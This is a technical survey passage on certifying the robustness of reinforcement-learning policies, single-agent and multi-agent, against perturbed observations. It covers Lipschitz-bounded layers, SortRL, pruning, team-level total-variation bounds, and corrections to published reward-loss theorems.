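According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds available in polynomial time but scales badly to deep and wide networks, because its matrix has a row for every hidden unit. A robot policy with two hidden layers of 256 units needs a little over 500 rows, which is probably manageable, but image networks are far larger. ECLipsE is a faster variant that processes the layers one at a time. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) states that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight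 as LipSDP's and that its memory use does not grow with depth.

Bound propagation bounds the network's outputs for all observations within ε of a given one, without computing a Lipschitz constant. The simplest version passes intervals through the layers. In the example with two cancelling units, if x = 1 and ε = 0.05, each hidden unit lies between 0.95 and 1.05, so the computed output range is −0.10 to 0.10, although the true output is always 0. More careful versions track how each unit depends on the input, which gives the exact answer here but takes more computation. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* describes the interval version as loose but the only one that scales. Every version must be rerun for each observation, which is a burden for a robot that chooses 50 actions a second.

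### Sandwich layers

Computing a tighter bound does not make the network any smoother. Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer builds the LipSDP condition into the weights, so training can only produce networks that satisfy it. The layer turns an input h into

g(h) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bh + b)

where σ is the activation, b is a free vector and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The matrices must satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. To ensure this, the program stores free matrices X and Y and a free vector s, and computes

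Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY
Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z)
Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹
Ψ = diag(eˢ)

Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust X, Y, s and b without restriction.

The layer never makes a change in its input larger. Let Δ be the change in the input, z the resulting change in the activations' outputs, and u = √2 BᵀΨz. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared length of the layer's output change is 2‖Ψz‖² − ‖u‖². The activations' slopes lie between 0 and 1, so ‖Ψz‖² ≤ u·Δ. The squared length is therefore at most 2u·Δ − ‖u‖² = ‖Δ‖² − ‖Δ − u‖², which cannot exceed ‖Δ‖².

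With a single unit and Ψ = 1, the incoming weight is √2 sin θ and the outgoing weight is √2 cos θ for some angle θ. At 60° these are 1.22 and 0.71, so one weight can exceed 1 if the other is small enough. In larger networks, the product of all the layer norms can exceed 1 while the bound stays at 1. Wang and Manchester prove that every network that satisfies the LipSDP condition has this form.

Training a network of Sandwich layers requires computing a matrix inverse for each layer at every update. After training, a fully connected network can store the final weights and run at normal speed. *LipKernel* (2024) reports that convolutional Sandwich layers, which process images, still need Fourier transforms and matrix inverses when they run, and proposes a layer that avoids both.

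### Which layer works best for a policy?

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested these layers on two single-agent tasks. In one, pendulum swing-up, a motor swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. The best policies reverse the motor abruptly, so smoother policies score lower. A Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained policy. The Sandwich policy could still hold the pendulum up when its observations arrived 0.1 seconds late or when an attacker changed them by 0.11 in the ℓ2 norm, but the unconstrained policy could not. Tightening the bound to 3 harmed performance.

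The other task was the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Barbara and colleagues trained four networks for each setting and played 20 games under each attack. The table shows some of the averages. The measured slope is the steepest response a search found, so it is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

| Layer | Lipschitz bound | Measured slope | Score without attack | Smallest ℓ2 attack that beat the policy |
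|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | already losing |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| AOL | 10 | 2.95 | −16.9 | already losing |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

Spectral normalisation never produced a winning policy at bounds of 5, 10 or 20. At a bound of 10, the policy's measured slope was only 2.78, so the method was too conservative. Cayley layers came closest to their bound, but Sandwich layers scored higher and withstood larger attacks. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the greater freedom of the Sandwich weights. But all the networks used training settings chosen for an ordinary network, and those with spectral normalisation learned very slowly, so different settings might narrow the gap.

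The Pong results show robustness experimentally but do not test the certificates, which are vacuous at this attack size. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. If the network rescales them to between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 attack of 200 becomes 0.78, and a Lipschitz bound of 10 limits total variation to 0.354 × 10 × 0.78 ≈ 2.8. Without rescaling, the limit is about 700. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so neither limit guarantees anything. The pendulum bound is informative because it limits the change in action to 4 × 0.11 = 0.44, while the torque ranges from −1 to 1.

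Later work partly supports this ranking. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses these layers in networks for proving that a controller is stable. For a pendulum, the region that the system provably never leaves covered 59.52% of the state space with spectral normalisation, 61.31% with orthogonal layers and 73.75% with Sandwich layers. For a pole balanced on a cart, it covered between 5.30% and 5.40% with all three. Brau and colleagues, who survey the field up to October 2026, decline to rank the constructions because the best choice depends on memory, available computing power and the radius required.

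Some successors, such as LipsNet++ (2025), drop the built-in bound. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) describes LipsNet++ as filtering noise out of the observations and penalising steep slopes during training.

### SortRL and the ℓ∞ norm

Sandwich and orthogonal layers control changes in the ℓ2 norm. For an ℓ∞ budget, the obvious counterpart is to limit each row's sum of absolute weights. Wu, Jin and colleagues divide each matrix by its largest such sum and multiply it by a trainable positive number. They add a penalty when the product of these numbers exceeds a target. The final product may still exceed the target, but it is a valid Lipschitz bound either way.

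*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves that networks with row sums of at most 1 can certify only very small radii on some tasks. Suppose a robot has to tell whether any of the 25 cells around it is occupied, where 0 means empty and 1 means occupied. A rule based on the largest reading gives the right answer as long as every reading is off by less than 0.5. But for some set of examples, no such network can certify a radius above 1/(2 × 25) = 0.02. A unit that weighs all the cells equally can give each one a weight of only 1/25, so one occupied cell barely changes its output.

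Each unit in SortNet, the paper's alternative, adds its own biases to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and sums them with fixed weights (1 − r), (1 − r)r, (1 − r)r², …, where 0 ≤ r < 1. With r = 0.5, inputs (0.2, 0.7) and biases (−0.5, −0.1), the absolute values are 0.3 and 0.6, and the output is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.375. The first three steps cannot enlarge a change in the ℓ∞ norm, and neither can the sum, because its weights add up to at most 1. The network therefore has a Lipschitz bound of 1 for any values of the biases, which are its only learned parameters.

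Nie and colleagues use SortNet in SortRL, whose certified radius is half the top action's lead. SortNet is hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its outputs are never negative and build up from layer to layer, so the program has to subtract each layer's average output, but that average keeps shifting as the agent learns and visits new states. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary network first and record its actions at 50,000 states for control tasks or 100,000 for video games. They then train SortNet to copy those actions. An extra penalty widens the top action's lead wherever SortNet chooses the same action as the ordinary network but by a small lead, and the penalty's weight increases during training.

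Nie and colleagues attacked every frame of four Atari games with ten gradient steps designed to change the agent's action. The table compares SortRL with DQN, a standard algorithm also used to train the teacher, and with the best earlier method.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, ε = 5/255 | Best earlier method, ε = 5/255 | SortRL, ε = 5/255 | SortRL actions certified, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
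| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 29.1 | 33.9 | 99.94% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 31,545 | 40,905 | 99.98% |
| Pong | 21 | −20.9 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 | 0 | 1,182.5 | 1,317.8 | 99.69% |

In Freeway, SortRL still scored 27.2 at ε = 20/255, compared with 21.2 for the best earlier method. On four control tasks, its reward generally fell more slowly than its teacher's as the attack budget rose to 0.2, but it scored slightly lower than the teacher on MountainCar and LunarLander when there was no attack.

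The certified percentages apply to a budget of 1/255, while the scores at 5/255 are measurements against one attack. Even when 99.98% of actions are certified, an attacker might change some of the rest. A stable policy is also not necessarily a skilled one. In the game Jumper, SortRL scored about 9.1 on its training levels at every budget, but only about 4.7 on new levels.

### Can pruning hurt robustness?

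Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Pedley and colleagues prove that pruning never raises their surrogate Lipschitz bound, the product of substitute norms introduced earlier. Their title, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

The two identical hidden units with output weights +1 and −1 are a counterexample. Removing the −1 weight changes the output from 0 to ReLU(x). This raises the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to 1 but lowers the surrogate from 2 to 1.41, so the certificate improves even though the network becomes more sensitive. This could matter in practice if such a pair cancels out the input from an unreliable sensor in an otherwise useful network. Pedley and colleagues note that their sharper local bound may rise under pruning, and that further training can enlarge the remaining weights.

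Their experiments used three simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah. They compared four ways of choosing weights to remove, tested each network against four attacks, and averaged the results over five training runs. The baseline was an unpruned network trained to resist attacks. They reported the best balance between performance with and without attacks when 30–50% of weights were removed for Hopper and Walker2d, and 50–70% for HalfCheetah. Walker2d's robustness collapsed beyond 50%.

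The appendix isn't fully consistent with this. The text recommends magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and the appendix lists its best levels as 30% for Hopper, 90% for HalfCheetah and 70% for Walker2d. Even at its best level, a variant of magnitude pruning reduced Walker2d's reward to 0.90 of the baseline's, both with and without attacks. So pruning can worsen measured robustness as well as true sensitivity.

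Removing weights at random gave the highest average reward under attack on all three robots, between 1.33 and 1.37 times the baseline, although the text describes it as the least reliable method. The surrogate may explain this result. If a layer's weights are normally distributed, removing a random half eliminates about half of their sum of squares, while removing the smallest half eliminates only about 7%, so random pruning tightens the bound much more. However, there were only five runs, and the best pruning levels were chosen from the same results.

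Pedley and colleagues mention up to 25% higher "certified robustness" in their introduction, but their experiments measure reward under attack, and they don't give a value of the bound for any trained policy.

### Smoothness in chosen directions

A single Lipschitz bound limits all directions equally, although a policy may need to react sharply in some and not in others. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) replaces the single number with a matrix K and requires that KKᵀ − JJᵀ have no negative eigenvalues, where J is the policy's Jacobian. If K is diagonal with entries 1 and 5, the first action coordinate can have a slope of at most 1 and the second at most 5.

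He and Nakamura enforce their limits with a training penalty, so they don't prove a bound. A designer could prove one by placing a fixed matrix K after a network of Sandwich layers with a Lipschitz bound of 1, because the condition then holds at every observation.

Their experiments use a related limit on the robot's stiffness, which is how strongly it resists a push. The limit varies by direction, for example 200 for horizontal movement of the robot's centre of mass and 20,000 for vertical movement. A joint's effective stiffness is its motor controller's gain multiplied by (1 − 0.25 × the policy's slope with respect to that joint's position). If the gain is 100 and the stiffness must be at most 40, the slope must be at least 2.4. Softening the robot can therefore make its policy more sensitive to a false joint reading, so this limit does not protect against attacks on observations.

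The constraint seems to help with physical shocks. When He and Nakamura dropped a 2.5 kg weight tied to the hand of a real Unitree G1 robot, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a policy without the constraint. They didn't test a policy with the same bound in every direction on the real robot, so this result doesn't show how much choosing directions helped. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within its limit. In simulation, a hand with a stiffness limit of 200 newtons per metre had a measured stiffness of about 400.

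### From one agent to a team

All these policy experiments involve single agents, but some of the methods apply directly to teams. If all the agents run copies of one network, as Ahmed's four warehouse robots do, a single global Lipschitz bound covers every agent, because it holds for every pair of observations. Adding agents does not increase the computation needed for the bound. If each agent has its own network, each network needs its own bound. A network that only evaluates the team during training needs no bound, because it chooses no actions after deployment. Certified radii can differ between agents even when they share a network, because each agent's radius depends on its lead at its own observation.

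Sharing a network can weaken certificates when agents play different roles. If three robots could work with a bound of 2 but a fourth needs 10 to direct traffic at a crossing, the shared network needs a bound of 10, so all four get the weaker certificate.

None of these papers reports training a team with Sandwich or SortNet layers, or pruning a team's networks. Smoothness may reduce performance more on tasks that need coordination than it did on the pendulum. When two robots reach a crossing at almost the same time, one has to go and the other has to wait, and a tiny difference in their positions may decide which goes first. SortRL's training method could also work less well for teams. It trains a policy to copy its teacher's actions at states the teacher visited, but one robot's copying error can put all the others in situations the teacher never faced.

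## How does the guarantee change with many agents and many time steps?

The certificates described so far bound how far one agent's action probabilities can move at one time step. An attacker who perturbs several agents' observations at once can move the team's joint action distribution further, and the effects can build up over an episode.

### Several attacked agents at one step

Suppose an attacker perturbs the observations of m agents, and every agent chooses its action independently given its own observation. The total variation distance between the joint action distributions with and without the attack is then at most the sum of the m individual distances. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018) contains a short proof. Each agent's normal and attacked actions can be sampled together so that they agree as often as possible. They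 then differ with probability equal to that agent's total variation distance. The two joint actions differ only if at least one agent's pair differs, which happens with probability at most the sum of the individual probabilities.

Agents that the attacker does not perturb add nothing to the sum, so the bound depends on the number of perturbed agents, m, and not on the size of the team. If the attacker can choose which agents to perturb, the certificate has to use the m largest individual bounds.

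In the running example, a softmax agent whose logits move by at most 0.15 has a total variation bound of 0.053. The bounds for ten such agents sum to 0.53. For 19 agents the sum exceeds 1, so the combined bound is vacuous.

KL divergence leads to a tighter bound, because it adds up over independent agents and Pinsker's inequality then takes a square root. For a softmax agent, the KL divergence equals half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the action probabilities at some point between the old logits and the new ones. A quantity that stays within an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4. Here w is the spread of the logit changes, which is at most √2 × 0.15 ≈ 0.212, so each agent's KL divergence is at most 0.212²/8 ≈ 0.0056. For ten agents the total is at most 0.056, and Pinsker's inequality gives

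total variation ≤ √(0.056/2) ≈ 0.17

In general, the bound for m attacked softmax agents with the same L and ε is

total variation ≤ √m × (√2/4) × L × ε

When m = 1, this equals the earlier single-agent bound, so deriving it through KL divergence does not loosen it. In the running example, the bound stays below 1 until the attacker perturbs 356 agents.

The true distance can come close to this bound. Suppose each of ten robots is equally likely to go left or right, and the attack shifts each robot's logits toward left by 0.15 in the ℓ2 norm. Each robot then goes left with probability 0.553. The event that best separates the two joint distributions is "at least six robots go left", and its probability rises from 0.377 to 0.512. The joint total variation distance is therefore 0.135, compared with the bound of 0.17 and the sum of 0.53.

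This improvement requires more information than the individual distances. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that the joint distance lies between roughly the square root of the sum of the squared individual distances and their sum. For m equal distances, these bounds differ by a factor of about √m, and no estimate that uses only the individual distances can close the gap. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) shows that the joint distance can reach either bound, up to constant factors, even if every agent has the same pair of distributions, so the gap remains for a team whose robots all run one network.

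Rare actions can bring the joint distance close to the plain sum. If each of ten agents normally never takes some action but takes it with probability 0.053 under attack, the chance that at least one takes it rises from 0 to 42%. The softmax certificate rules this out because it limits the change in an action's odds to a factor of e^0.212 ≈ 1.24, so a very rare action remains very rare under attack.

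Gaussian agents with equal, fixed noise behave similarly. Their joint distribution is also Gaussian, and m shifts of size d combine into one shift of size √m × d. With shifts of 0.15 and σ = 0.5, ten agents have a joint total variation distance of 0.36, while their individual distances sum to 1.19, which is vacuous as a bound.

### When choices are not independent

Both bounds can fail if the agents share a source of randomness. Suppose two robots at a crossing use the same coin flip to decide who goes first. On heads the first robot goes and the second waits, and on tails they do the reverse. A false reading then makes the second robot go on heads and wait on tails. Each robot still goes half the time, so both individual distances are 0. But they now always go together or wait together, which never happened before, so the joint distance is 1. A valid certificate has to treat the coin as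 part of each robot's observation and bound the policies separately for heads and tails. The second robot's individual distance is then 1, which matches the joint distance.

A central controller that picks every action from all the observations can be treated as a single agent with one long observation, since it has no separate policies whose distances could be added. If m parts of that observation each change by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm, the whole changes by up to √m × ε, so the softmax bound again grows with √m, but L is now the Lipschitz bound of the central network. In the ℓ∞ norm, the whole changes by at most ε. One softmax over all joint actions is practical only for small teams, because ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. Robots that send each other messages need similar treatment, since one robot's false reading changes the inputs of the others.

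The √m result still holds under some kinds of dependence between agents. Suppose the robots act one after another within a step, and the attacker chooses each false reading after seeing the earlier robots' actions. The attacked actions are then correlated, although the normal ones are independent. *Testing thresholds for high-dimensional sparse random geometric graphs* (2021) uses a version of the chain rule that fits this case. The total KL divergence is a sum with one term per agent, and each term is an average over the earlier agents' actions. The single-agent bound still applies to every term, which gives the same √m result.

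### From one step to an episode

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that converts a limit on total variation into a limit on lost reward for a single agent. Let D be the largest total variation distance that any permitted false reading can cause in any state, and let R be the largest absolute reward for one step. Under the worst adversary, the expected discounted reward from any starting state falls by at most

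2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D

The proof treats the attacked policy as another policy acting on the true state, and applies an earlier result on the difference in value between two policies. One part of the bound covers the reward the agent loses directly by acting differently, and the other covers the effect of reaching different states as a result.

The published constant is slightly too small. The first part lacks a factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the proof averages over states with weights that add up to 1, while the discounted steps have a total weight of 1/(1 − γ). With this factor restored, the bound becomes

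loss ≤ 2RD/(1 − γ)²

An example confirms the error. A robot earns 1 per step while it stays on a path. If it takes one wrong action, it receives −1 at that step and every later step. It never makes this mistake without an attack, but makes it with probability 0.01 per step under attack. With γ = 0.5, the attack lowers the expected discounted total from 2 to about 1.921, a loss of 0.079. The published formula gives a bound of only 0.06, while the corrected one gives 0.08. The error matters little for long horizons. At γ = 0.99, the published constant is 19,802 and the corrected one is 20,000. Pedley and colleagues use the same constant in their pruning theorem, and Nie and colleagues use a version of it with KL divergence.

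Bukharin and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way, as the theoretical basis for a method of training teams. With rewards between −1 and 1, their Theorem 3.3 limits the loss to

2Lε/(1 − γ)²

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the sum of absolute changes in the action probabilities, so Lε is twice the total variation bound. The proof replaces normal decisions with attacked ones, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the distribution of later states by at most Lε, so after t steps the distribution has drifted by at most t × Lε. With discounting, this drift costs at most γLε/(1 − γ)² over the episode, and the direct effect of the altered actions costs at most Lε/(1 − γ). Together these make exactly Lε/(1 − γ)². Bukharin and colleagues round both parts up and so publish a bound twice as large. Without the rounding, their result matches the corrected bound of Zhang and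 colleagues.

Neither theorem assumes a smooth environment. Zhang and colleagues consider adversaries that always give the same false reading in the same state, while Bukharin and colleagues also allow the perturbation to vary over time. Neither result directly covers networks with memory.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The bound of Bukharin and colleagues is then 20,000 × Lε, which is vacuous unless Lε is below 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the values span 20 and the bound is 200 × Lε, so Lε must be below 0.1. In general, the bound is informative only if Lε is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, this limits the total variation to 0.005, or half a percentage point, per decision. The tighter version of the bound allows twice as much.

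Bukharin and colleagues correctly remark that their theorem applies unchanged to teams if the state and action are those of the whole team. However, L is then the Lipschitz constant of the joint policy, which grows with the number of agents under attack. In the running example, where softmax agents have a network bound of 3, ten attacked agents need an ε below 0.030 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.003 at γ = 0.99, even with the tighter version and the square-root bound. Both limits are below the example's budget of 0.05.

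### Why the bounds are so pessimistic

The linked draws from the one-step proof also work over time. Run the team once with the attack and once without it, and link the actions and the environment's randomness so that the two runs stay together as long as possible. At each step they part with probability at most D. After that, the attacked run can lose at most the full range of values that remain. Adding this up over the episode gives

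loss ≤ D/(1 − γ + γD) × the full range of values

The robot on the path reaches this bound exactly, since one mistake there ruins everything that follows. Without information about the environment, a proof can't rule out such a path, so no bound that uses only D and γ can be lower. The bound never exceeds the full range but can come close to it. At γ = 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps matter. If D = 0.053, the chance that the runs diverge within 100 steps can be as high as 99.6%, and the bound is 85% of the range.

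This argument already includes the effect on teammates. If one robot jams an aisle, the others observe the jam correctly and respond with their usual policies. They may clear it quickly, but the bound is no tighter when they do, because it uses the worst-case loss from the moment the perturbed and unperturbed runs differ.

Pedley and colleagues tighten the bound by replacing the largest distance with an average over the states that the unattacked agent visits. This is valid because the linked runs visit the same states until they diverge. Suppose a policy gives one action 99% probability in 95% of the visited states, where the distance is at most about 0.0024, and is almost evenly split between actions in the rest, where the distance can reach 0.053. The average is then at most about 0.0049. At γ = 0.99, this makes the corrected reward bound 49% of the range, compared with a vacuous 530%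 for the largest distance. If the average is estimated from sample runs, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

If the attacker can perturb only K steps, the attacked and unattacked runs can first diverge only during those steps, so the loss is at most a fraction K × D of the range. For five steps and D = 0.053, that is 27%, whatever the value of γ.

Softmax policies allow a further improvement, because KL divergence adds up over time steps as well as over agents. The environment follows the same rules in both runs, so it adds no divergence. In the running example, t steps with m attacked agents produce a KL divergence of at most t × m × 0.0056. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between the two runs up to that point is at most √(t × m) × 0.053. This bound grows with the square root of time, so the limit on lost reward grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ)^1.5 instead of 1/(1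 − γ)².

The path example does not contradict this, because the attack there introduces a mistake that the robot never made before, which cannot happen with a certified softmax policy. An attack that can raise the odds of a mistake by at most 24% matters only if the robot already makes that mistake fairly often. On this path, a policy with that 24% limit loses at most about 5% of the range for any γ.

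The table applies the four bounds to the running example. Each figure is a percentage of the full range of values, so a bound above 100% guarantees nothing. The columns for ten agents use the square-root bound.

| Bound on lost reward | 1 agent, γ = 0.9 | 10 agents, γ = 0.9 | 1 agent, γ = 0.99 | 10 agents, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues, as published | 106% | 335% | 1,061% | 3,354% |
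| Zhang and colleagues, corrected | 53% | 168% | 530% | 1,677% |
| Linked runs | 36% | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| KL divergence over the whole run | 15% | 48% | 47% | 149% |

Much lower bounds on the loss require facts about the environment. If one wrong joint action, followed by normal behaviour, never lowers the team's return by more than c, the total loss is at most cD/(1 − γ). For example, if a robot can always undo a wrong step while losing only 2, the loss at γ = 0.99 and D = 0.053 is at most 10.6, or about 5% of the range. But c depends on the environment and on how well the team recovers, so limiting it requires a separate proof from the Lipschitz bound.

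### A bound on safety costs

Zhu and colleagues use an assumption of this kind to bound a team's safety cost. Their first theorem covers an attack on a single decision, after which the team behaves normally. The expected safety cost rises by at most

2 × m² × ε × L × c × (p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here L is the largest of the agents' Lipschitz constants, measured in total variation, c reflects how strongly one agent's action can affect the safety cost, and p is the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state under any joint action. The bound grows linearly with ε but quadratically with m. Zhu and colleagues conclude that perturbing more agents may do more harm than perturbing each one more strongly.

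The m² factor comes from multiplying two bounds that each contain m. The joint action distribution moves by at most m × Lε, and changing all m actions changes the expected cost by at most m times one agent's influence.

However, the theorem's own assumptions give a bound that grows only in proportion to m. To derive it, we can switch the agents from their normal to their attacked distributions one at a time. Each switch moves one agent's distribution by at most Lε, and that agent's action can change the expected cost by at most its own influence, whatever the others do. Each switch therefore changes the expected cost by at most Lε times one agent's influence, and m switches change it by at most m times as much. The factor of 2 also disappears, so for three agents the multiplier falls from 2m² = 18 to m = 3. In this bound, doubling the number of attacked agents has the same effect as doubling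 ε, so the theorem is not evidence that the number of agents matters more.

The same one-at-a-time argument works for rewards, and it gives a tighter bound than the square-root one when each agent can do only a little damage. If each of ten attacked robots can affect only a tenth of the team's reward, adding up their effects gives a bound of 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit, while the square-root bound is √10 ≈ 3.2. If any one of them can block the aisle for everybody, adding up their effects gives 10, so the square-root bound of 3.2 is tighter.

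For an attack that lasts the whole episode, the second theorem of Zhu and colleagues adds a term that grows with m³ε² to account for the unusual states that the attacked team reaches. This term is also unnecessary, because their appendix bounds the loss from an attack lasting K steps without any cubic term. That bound stays finite as K grows without limit, approaching the one-step bound, taken at the worst state, divided by 1 − γ.

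These corrections make the bound much smaller, but still too large to be useful. Take three attacked agents, with γ = 0.99, Lε = 0.05, c = 1 and p = 0. The published episode bound allows the cost to rise by about 274,000. Dropping the cubic term reduces this to 8,910, and switching agents one at a time reduces it to 1,485. If the team's cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100, so all three bounds are vacuous. The last one falls below 100 only if c × Lε is under about 0.0034. The value of p hardly matters, because it is at most 1 and is added to a term equal to 99. The bound is therefore barely tighter in an environment where unsafe states are hard to reach.

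The theorems also depend on several assumptions:

- The agents' policies are fixed and respond only to their current inputs.
- The agents act independently given those inputs.
- The attacker perturbs the same m agents throughout.
- Every policy has a finite Lipschitz constant around its current input.
- One agent's influence on the safety cost stays within the limit set by c and p.
- For the episode bound, the unattacked team already meets its safety budget.

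Zhu and colleagues do not compute L or c for the policies in their main experiments. Their theorems describe how the risk could scale, but they don't certify a safety cost for any of the trained teams.

In the experiment described earlier, perturbing three of six agents raised one policy's safety cost from 0 to 21.4 without lowering its reward. Perturbing one agent raised the cost to 8.3, and perturbing two raised it to 10.7. In the same tests on three other policies, going from one perturbed agent to three multiplied the increase in cost by 1.6 to 3.2, whereas growth with the square of m would have multiplied it by nine.

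These measurements fit a proportional bound better than a quadratic one, but they are weak evidence about the worst case. They record the undiscounted total cost of each episode, which varies widely between runs. The measured cost also did not rise steadily with ε. A larger ε permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst possible cost cannot fall as ε grows. Where the measured cost fell by more than chance would explain, the tests at the larger ε missed the worst perturbation.

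## Does training a cooperative team to act smoothly give a guarantee?

The policies with built-in Lipschitz bounds all controlled single agents. Methods for teams usually leave the network unrestricted and penalise it during training when its output changes too much. Several later papers compare their results with ERNIE, a method of this kind that Bukharin and colleagues introduced in 2023. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes ERNIE as extending to teams the penalties that Zhang and colleagues, among others, used for single agents. ERNIE makes teams more robust in many tests, but it gives no guarantee, because the search it uses to estimate the largest change in output can miss that change.

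### How ERNIE trains a team

For an agent with observation o, the penalty is

R(o) = the maximum of D(π(o + δ), π(o)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D is the KL divergence if the policy is stochastic. If the network outputs a single action or a list of scores, D is the size of the change in the output. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the sum of the agents' average penalties. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, while a very large λ produces agents that ignore their observations.

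Finding the exact maximum is hard, so ERNIE searches for it. It starts at a nonzero δ, because D has its minimum at δ = 0 and so has no slope there. It then computes the direction in which D rises fastest, moves δ a little that way, and repeats these two steps K times. Finally, it adjusts the policy's weights to reduce D at the δ it found.

Bukharin and colleagues found this unstable and recast it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond. The policy is the leader and the search is the follower. The δ that the search finds depends on the policy's weights, and the Stackelberg version accounts for this dependence when updating the weights.

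Suppose the policy outputs w × x, with w = 1, and D is the squared change in output, (wδ)². The search starts at δ = 0.05, and one gradient step with step size 0.5 takes it to 0.10. With δ held fixed there, the slope of the penalty with respect to w is 2wδ² = 0.02. But a smaller w would also have shortened the search step, which adds another 0.02 to the slope. The Stackelberg update includes both terms, so it pushes w down twice as hard. Computing the extra term takes only two additional passes through the network.

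If the search reached the exact maximum, this extra term would normally vanish, because moving δ slightly within the budget would not change D to first order. Because the search stops early, the term remains and also rewards weights that make the search less effective, even if they do not make the policy smoother.

ERNIE's second penalty deals with teammates that act unexpectedly. It measures how much the team's estimated value changes when up to K agents switch actions. The program tries every action for every agent, keeps the switch that changes the estimate most, and repeats until K agents have switched. With four agents and five actions each, every round takes 20 evaluations. The search can miss two switches that matter only in combination, but it is exact for K = 1, which Bukharin and colleagues found sufficient. The penalty concerns altered actions, which an observation certificate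 doesn't cover.

For large populations, Bukharin and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, in which each agent responds to the distribution of all agents' states instead of to each one separately. The search perturbs that distribution and measures the change by Wasserstein distance. In practice, the program penalizes this distance instead of capping it, so there is no fixed limit on the perturbation for a certificate to refer to.

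### Why a small penalty is not a certificate

The penalty does not give a certificate, because a gradient search returns the largest change it found, which is a lower bound on the maximum, and a certificate needs an upper bound. If the search did find the true maximum, the penalty would certify that observation. By Pinsker's inequality, a maximum KL divergence of 0.0056 would prove that total variation is at most 0.053.

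The function 3 × ReLU(x) shows how large the error can be. Suppose the true reading is x = −0.10 and the budget is 0.15. The output is 0 for every reading up to 0, then rises to 0.15 at x = 0.05. A search that starts on the flat part returns a change of 0 because it has no slope to follow. If the starting point is uniformly random within the budget, the search starts there five times out of six. With five independent starts, all five miss the rise about 40% of the time.

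The penalty also applies only to training observations, and an attack can push a team into situations it never met in training. Even on the training observations, a low average divergence can hide a large one. An average of 0.001 over 1,000 observations can mean a divergence of 1 at one of them and 0 at the rest. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) argues that, in single-agent methods, averaging over a batch leaves some worst-case data with too little smoothing.

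If agents take their top-scoring action, a guarantee also requires that action to score far enough above the others. SortRL's training widens this gap when it is small, but ERNIE's penalty has no term for it.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, bound a single agent's loss of performance by an existing penalty plus a KL divergence between the normal and worst-case policies. They also adjust the penalty's weight automatically during training, whereas ERNIE requires a search over values of λ. Their result explains why adding a KL penalty helps, but it certifies a trained agent only if someone can bound the worst case from above.

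### Can a smooth policy be nearly optimal?

A penalty for sharp responses could cost a lot of reward. Bukharin and colleagues argue that it need not if the environment is smooth. In their definition, moving the state by a small distance changes the reward by at most L_r times that distance. It changes the next-state probabilities, summed over absolute differences, by at most L_P times that distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the value of taking a given action then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

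L_Q = L_r + γL_P/(1 − γ)

The first term covers the immediate reward, and the second covers the chance of reaching a different next state, from which the remaining reward is at most 1/(1 − γ) in size. With L_r = L_P = 1, L_Q is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

This definition excludes some of the environments that Bukharin and colleagues give as examples, such as the simulated pendulum. The pendulum's motion is deterministic, so two different positions lead to two different next positions. The total variation between those outcomes is 1 however close they are, which makes L_P infinite. Random disturbances would make L_P finite. If the disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the gap between the two positions stayed the same, L_P would be about 80.

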